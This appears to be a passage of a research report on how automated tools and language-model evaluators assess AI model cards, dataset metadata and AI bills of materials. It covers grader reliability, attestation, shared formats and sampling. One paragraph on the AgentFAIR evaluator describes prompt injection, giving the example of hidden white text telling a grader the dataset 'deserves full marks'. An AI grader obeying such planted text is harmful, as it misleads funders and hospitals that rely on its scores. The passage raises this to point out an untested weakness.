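Later studies suggest that some language models can assess technical documentation much as experts do. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge whether 120 excerpts of documentation complied with particular articles of the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training also rated each excerpt from 1 to 5. The best model's ratings, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a weighted kappa of 0.863 with the experts' median rating and were within one point of it on all but seven excerpts.

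Scores depended heavily on the grader. The model o3 mini was more generous than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and harsher on 1.7%, so a company that could choose its grader could get a higher score for the same documentation by choosing o3 mini. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical made it less generous but made its ratings worse in other ways. The experts did not agree closely with each other, with a reliability of 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

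All the excerpts in AIReg-Bench describe AI systems that do not exist, and were written by a cheap language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The legal experts still gave them a median rating of 4 out of 5 for plausibility as real company documents. AIReg-Bench can therefore test whether a grader interprets a text correctly, but not whether the grader would notice that the text is false.

Good average results can also hide unreliable individual grades. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading language models grade work by 32 others, in 105,600 evaluations. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for individual pieces of work was only 0.72. The graders were least consistent on the best work. If the same holds for model cards, a language model could rank developers fairly consistently, but its grade for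 the one card a hospital needs to assess could still be unreliable.

Song and colleagues argue that graders often write sophisticated critiques but base their scores on surface features. Giving them a rubric with the same structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement, so some of the agreement seems to come from the form of the rubric rather than the quality of the work.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports better results for cheap graders. With a good rubric, small models graded exam answers as well as the most expensive ones. Without one, scores rose and the graders agreed less with each other. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer. This is consistent with the other findings, because an exam has an official answer and a model card usually does not. A grader can compare a student's "1789" with the answer key, but it cannot tell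 from a model card how many chemistry questions the developer really asked.

### Choosing the score to report

A publisher can also improve a score without editing anything by trying several tools and reporting the best result. Sharma (2025) lists six FAIR assessment tools, two of which are self-assessments. The other four use three different sets of metrics. Publishers can sometimes also choose which version of a tool to use or which of a dataset's web addresses to enter.

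If four tools' scores for a dataset follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 15 points that Chen and Pai found, the highest will be about 15 points above the average. A publisher who reports only the highest score could then truthfully advertise 75% for a dataset that averages 60%.

None of the studies here documents a publisher leaving out unfavorable scores, but this would be hard to detect because readers see only the published ones. Hahnel's service reduces the problem by combining five frameworks, and a funder could reduce it further by naming the tool, version and address before anyone runs the test.

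### When a higher score is a real improvement

Editing metadata to satisfy a tool can also help readers. The health dataset AI-READI first scored 67% on F-UJI. FAIR Data Innovations Hub's *Making FAIR Practical* (2025) lists five failed checks, covering search engines, vocabularies, the description of the contents, provenance and file formats. After the team added JSON-LD to the landing page, the score rose to 100%.

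The team worked from the list of failed checks, so in a sense it was aiming at the score. But the new metadata also let a program read the files' size, format, address, licence and access conditions before anyone requests the data. The new provenance entries name the dataset's source and the activity that produced it. They are useful if they lead to a proper account of how the researchers collected the data, but much less so if they only name the activity. FAIR Data Innovations Hub does not report whether more people found or reused the dataset afterwards.

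*AutoFAIR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that makes such edits automatically. It finds details such as dates, places and institutions in a page's text and puts them into a standard machine-readable format. Ma, Liu and colleagues applied it to 7,124 datasets, mostly about landslides and other mountain hazards, from 512 websites. FAIR scores rose on all four websites shown in the study, but the gains depended on what the pages already contained, because the tool could not supply a missing licence or permanent identifier. This makes it safer than a system that fills gaps from similar records, although it may raise scores less.

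Ma and colleagues also compared how many datasets a user would find by searching for "collapse". Their website returned 58, compared with 28 on Findata, 26 on Dimensions and 13 on Google Dataset Search. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they had stocked their website with mountain-hazard data and did not report how many of the 58 results were relevant.

A simple test for telling real improvements from inflated scores is to ask whether a reader can now do or verify something that was impossible before. The table applies it to four possible edits to a web page for a set of 500 hazardous chemistry questions:

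| Edit | Likely effect on an automated score | What a reader can newly do or verify |
|---|---|---|
| Add a machine-readable link to the file | Rises | Download the questions with a program |
| Add an MIT licence without checking who owns questions taken from textbooks | Rises | Nothing, and the reader may copy them illegally |
| Write "reviewed by experts" in a quality field | Rises if the tool counts that field | Nothing |
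| Post a PDF of the reviewers' corrections to each question | Stays the same | Check how thorough the review was |

To apply the test, someone has to try out the edit, since a download link may be dead or a PDF may be empty. The answer also depends on the reader, because the corrections would mean little to most software developers but a great deal to a chemist. The corrections would also take far longer to prepare than the other three edits, so a publisher with little time and a target score to reach will probably leave them out.

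## What can a machine check certify, and what must people check?

A reviewer may want five properties in a document: existence, readability, coverage, truth and adequacy. A program can check existence and readability almost completely, coverage to a large extent, and truth to a lesser extent. It cannot certify adequacy, because that depends on what the reader has to decide.

| Property | Strongest automatic check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
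|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Download the file, load it and compare its hash with the published one | The file works and is the one the publisher described | Whether it will still be there next year |
| Readability | Validate the document against a formal schema | A program can read every required field | Whether the fields contain anything useful |
| Coverage | Have a language model rate each topic and cite its evidence | The model found a passage it considers relevant | Whether the passage is true |
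| Truth | Repeat the calculation, or run it on hardware that signs the result | A known program got this result from these files | Whether the calculation was worth doing |
| Adequacy | Test for minimum requirements that the reader has set | The document meets those requirements | Whether they are the right ones for the decision |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so matching hashes show that two people have the same file. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, so a developer can publish the hash of a secret set of test questions.

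### Existence and readability

The simplest way to check that a model exists is to try to load it. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) reports that the software for MTEB, a collection of tests for models that convert text into numbers, automatically checks that each new model loads. This is stricter than following a link, which may lead to a page with no files. The software also checks that each new or modified dataset is available on Hugging Face and has complete metadata in a consistent format.

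A program tests readability by comparing a document with a schema, a formal list of the fields it must have and the kind of value that belongs in each. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) reports a trial on 25 AIBOMs, some real and some synthetic. The validator caught every error, including missing hashes and badly formatted dates. Analysts' average time per validation fell from 110 minutes to 41 because software took over the format checks, component comparison and the search for known security flaws.

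That is a real saving, but a valid AIBOM can still lack most of its model-card fields, as Erfan and colleagues found.

### Coverage and the new evaluators

Two evaluators from 2026 use language-model agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps with the help of other software. The first is AgentFAIR, which Chen and Pai presented in July. It works as follows:

1. A browser opens the dataset's landing page, including any text that JavaScript adds, and a program extracts the metadata.
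2. Thirteen agents each score one FAIR sub-principle from 0 to 3 and cite the field or passage that supports the score.
3. Another agent, the critic, looks for missing evidence and for scores that contradict each other, and can order a new assessment.
4. Ordinary code adds up the points and divides them by the 39 available.

AgentFAIR agreed with experts on 82% of 195 judgements, but this figure is hard to interpret without a simpler method for comparison. In its main run, AgentFAIR gave the same provenance score to 48 of 50 datasets and the same rich metadata score to 47. If the experts' scores were similarly uniform, a program that always gave the most common score would also often match them.

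The critic agent makes the scores more repeatable, but it intervened in 96% of assessments, so an intervention is a weak warning sign. It also uses the same language model as the other agents and may make the same mistakes. When Chen and Pai replaced that model with a larger one from the same company, 92 of 130 scores stayed the same and 121 were within one point of the original.

AgentFAIR costs about five cents per dataset. At that price, scoring the million public datasets on Hugging Face would cost about $54,000. It takes about 18 minutes per dataset, while the experts took between a few minutes and 20 minutes.

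Chen and Pai have not tested AgentFAIR against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a language model in the text it reads. A publisher could put "this dataset deserves full marks" in white letters on a white background. The sentence would not affect F-UJI's score, but it might lead a language model to give a higher one.

*From FAIR to AI-FAIR* (Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues, 2026) describes the second evaluator, a tool for ecology and biodiversity data that appeared in November. An agent rates each item on a checklist as "meets", "partial", "does not meet" or "not applicable". The checklist includes scientific details such as how researchers took their samples and calibrated their sensors. A fixed script, not the language model, then averages the ratings, leaving out inapplicable items.

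The AI-FAIR evaluator keeps the evidence for every rating, so a data manager who disagrees with a "partial" can see which passage the agent relied on. It also lists the records it could not open. The fixed script always gives the same score for the same ratings, but the ratings themselves may be wrong. Campolongo and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings, although two data publishers have begun pilots. Until someone makes that comparison, the tool is better suited to finding gaps in metadata than to certifying datasets.

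### Comparing a card with the model's files

Some statements in a model card are easy to check against the model's own files. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 popular models from the models' files and research papers. Two other language models then checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled their disagreements. The checks found no errors in 26 of the cards and one to three incorrect sections in each of the others.

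The jury also found sources that contradicted each other. For the speech-recognition model whisper-large-v3, the paper describes audio input with 80 frequency channels, while the configuration file specifies 128. Software reads the configuration file when it loads the model, so 128 is almost certainly right for this version. For the language model BLOOM, the paper gives a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens and the configuration file gives 250,880. Both may be correct if the larger number includes unused slots, which developers sometimes add for efficiency. A program can easily flag such mismatches, but someone who knows the model has to explain them.

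Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's verdicts by hand, because this would have required expertise in each model. Some models had too much material for the jury to read, so the researchers had to limit it to the files each card cited, and it could have missed contradictions in other files. In two cases, the jury reported a problem with a source only because the researchers had removed or shortened the file.

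A model's technical files contain little about how anyone tested it. When Toma and colleagues made new cards for the 26 models that had research papers, but withheld those papers, 23 of the cards had no overall test results. A program with only the configuration file could correct a wrong vocabulary size, but it could not confirm or refute the claim "We tested the model for dangerous chemistry knowledge."

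The files can also reveal where a model came from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) presents SemFin, which infers missing metadata from configuration files and repository tags. It found 155 patterns in how developers build models from earlier ones, 86 of which did not appear in the metadata developers had declared. The share of patterns with incompatible licences rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. SemFin's results are inferences, so a reviewer should check them before relying on them.

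Before checking other public sources, an auditor must establish that they describe the same model. For MetaGAI, Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare each paper with its GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Two experts independently judged 100 of these sets and agreed every time on whether the three sources matched. Their agreement shows that the question has a clear answer, but not that the language model answers it correctly. Neither expert judged whether the sources' contents were consistent.

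### What a signature proves

A digital signature proves that whoever holds a particular secret key approved a particular file. If a developer signs a model card it wrote, readers know who wrote the card and that nobody has changed it since, but the card can still be false. A signature supports the card's contents only if the signer observed what the card describes.

*AIBoMGen* presents a training platform where the developer can upload a dataset, a model and settings but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the input and output files, and signs an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) containing the hashes. Hashing and signing add about 0.4 seconds, whether training takes 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Anyone can later detect a substituted file by checking it against the recorded hash.

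This guarantee limits flexibility, since the prototype supports only certain kinds of models built with the software library TensorFlow. The guarantee also fails if someone steals the signing key. The platform would give biased or deliberately corrupted training data a valid signature too, because it "does not check for data quality or intent".

Hardware can take the platform's place as the observer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot alter or read. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran and what came out. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used this to make verifiable entries for model cards. To attest accuracy, the protected program runs the model on every test question and calculates:

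accuracy = correct answers ÷ number of questions

It then signs the accuracy together with the hashes of the model and the test set. Suppose a developer uses such a system to attest that a model scored 61% on 500 hazardous chemistry questions:

| Claim | Does the attestation prove it? |
|---|---|
| This model scored 61% on this file of questions | Yes |
| The model on the website is the one that took the test | Yes, if its hash matches |
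| The program counted refusals as wrong answers | Only to someone who reads the program's code |
| Chemists reviewed the questions | No |
| The questions are relevant to making a weapon | No |
| The developer did not run a harder test and keep the result private | No |

The signature would be just as valid if 400 of the 500 questions came from school textbooks. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness", and rely on outside certifiers to vouch for the quality of a test set. Attestation does make the certifiers' reviews reusable. A chemist can review the questions once and sign the file's hash, and anyone who sees that hash in a later result knows the developer used the reviewed questions.

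### What attestation costs

Duddu and colleagues found that attesting accuracy added less than 0.35% to the running time. But their baseline already ran in a trusted execution environment, and their largest model had under 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a developer and an auditor each load encrypted material into a protected environment. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed result. The auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions, so the system also suits dangerous test sets.

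Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost on an unprotected central processor, $2.61, divided by $0.12. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times with suitable graphics processors.

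To fit the model into memory, they also had to compress it. The compressed copy answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The attestation correctly describes the copy, but a reader who applies it to the original would underestimate what the original can do, which is dangerous where chemical weapons are concerned.

Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected graphics processors could not yet work together, which limited the size of the model. Hardware has since improved, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation for systems with several of these processors. Users still have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware.

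### Shared formats for test results

Even accurate test results can be hard to compare. LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, because the testers used different software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format in June that would show why such scores differ. Each record lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how to interpret the score. A record can also include every question and answer. The collection of these records covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

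A validator checks each record's structure before the record enters the collection. Few fields are compulsory, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include older results with missing details. On average across the 31 formats the results came from, 23% of results included the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% included the platform that ran the model. A record can therefore pass the check without the information needed to repeat the test.

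The question-by-question records allow a stronger check. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. On another, the official test and the rerun used different questions despite following the same instructions. Nobody could have found either problem from a model card that gave only the final score.

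Publishing every question in a hazardous chemistry test would be a mistake. The developer could instead publish the overall record and a hash of the full record, and show the full record to an auditor.

### Illustration: what a pass is worth

Even a check that recognises nearly every adequate card may not be good at certifying adequacy. In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 model cards are adequate for a hospital's needs. The check passes 95% of the adequate cards and 60% of the rest:

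| | Adequate | Inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 285 | 420 | 705 |
| Fail | 15 | 280 | 295 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The share of passes that are adequate is:

285 ÷ (285 + 420) = 40%

A pass raises the chance that a card is adequate from 30% to only 40%. A fail is much more informative, since 95% of failed cards are inadequate. The hospital could sensibly use this check to discard cards, but it would still have to read the ones that passed.

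For 90% of the cards that pass to be adequate, the check could pass at most about 32 of the 700 inadequate cards, or 4.5% instead of 60%. If developers learned to game the check so that 95% of the inadequate cards passed, only 30% of the cards that pass would be adequate, and the check would be worthless.

### Illustration: how many cards to sample

A small random sample can show whether a large collection has a problem. Suppose 5% of the cards in a large collection contain a false statement. The chance that a random sample of 59 includes at least one of them is:

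1 − 0.95^59 = 95%

The required sample size is practically the same for ten thousand cards or three million. If only 1% of the cards were false, the sample would have to include 299 cards.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises a false card. A reviewer who misses half of them would need a sample of 119 to have the same chance of noticing one. The reviewer also learns little about any card outside the sample. If 5% of Hugging Face's 3.2 million models had false cards, about 160,000 cards would be false, and a sample of 59 would contain about three of them. Finding those three would be enough to warn users about the collection, but it wouldn't help a hospital that needs to know whether one particular model's card is accurate.

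### Four design rules

A tool should report "could not be tested" separately from "failed", because a low score caused by a failed connection or a blocked robot is not evidence about the documentation. F-UJI scored 10 of Chen and Pai's 50 datasets at 11.5% or less because it could not resolve their identifiers. AgentFAIR, which uses its own criteria, scored the same ten between 54% and 82%.

The tool should automatically retry datasets it cannot test and mark any that remain untestable as unassessed, because following up by hand would be expensive. If 200,000 of a million datasets were untestable and each took an expert 20 minutes, the work would take about 67,000 hours. The main objection is that a publisher with poor documentation could block the tool on purpose. A funder could respond by asking for the metadata directly and treating a refusal as a fail.

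The second rule is to publish the log and the tool's version with every score. For evaluators that use language models, this includes the model, the instructions and the scoring rubric. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a strict form of this rule for funding agencies. The agency publishes hashes of these components in advance, and secure hardware attests that the evaluation used them, so the agency cannot quietly change the rubric after seeing the applications.

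Stating a version number takes very little effort, but a full log can expose confidential text and show publishers exactly what to imitate. Hashes avoid both problems, but they leave applicants unable to see why they lost points. A version number may also not be enough for a commercial language model, because the company can change the model without changing its name.

Results should also appear item by item, so that a hospital can see that a card has no safety tests even if a licence and a paper link have raised its total. A single number would let people rank thousands of cards without reading 30 results for each, but the ranking would depend on how the items are weighted. A user who needs a quick filter can instead set two or three compulsory items. Itemised results do make the check easier to game, because a developer can see which fields are empty and fill them with anything.

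That is one reason the fourth rule has people review a random sample of passes. Publishers have good reason to complain when their own card wrongly fails, but not when it wrongly passes. In the hospital's example, about 35 of 59 randomly chosen passes would be inadequate, so the reviewers would quickly see that the check was too lenient.

An analyst needed 41 minutes for an AIBOM. At that rate, 59 reviews would take about 40 hours. A funder or a large website could manage that, but 41 minutes is only enough to read a card closely and follow its sources. Checking whether testers did what the card describes may require logs and interviews, and 59 audits on the scale of METR's November assessment of Anthropic would take about 65,000 hours. Reviewers also disagree, so at least two should read some of the same cards.

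Random sampling is the wrong method when a single false pass could do great harm. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that may be able to explain how to make nerve agents, relevant experts should examine the evidence every time, whatever score the documentation gets.
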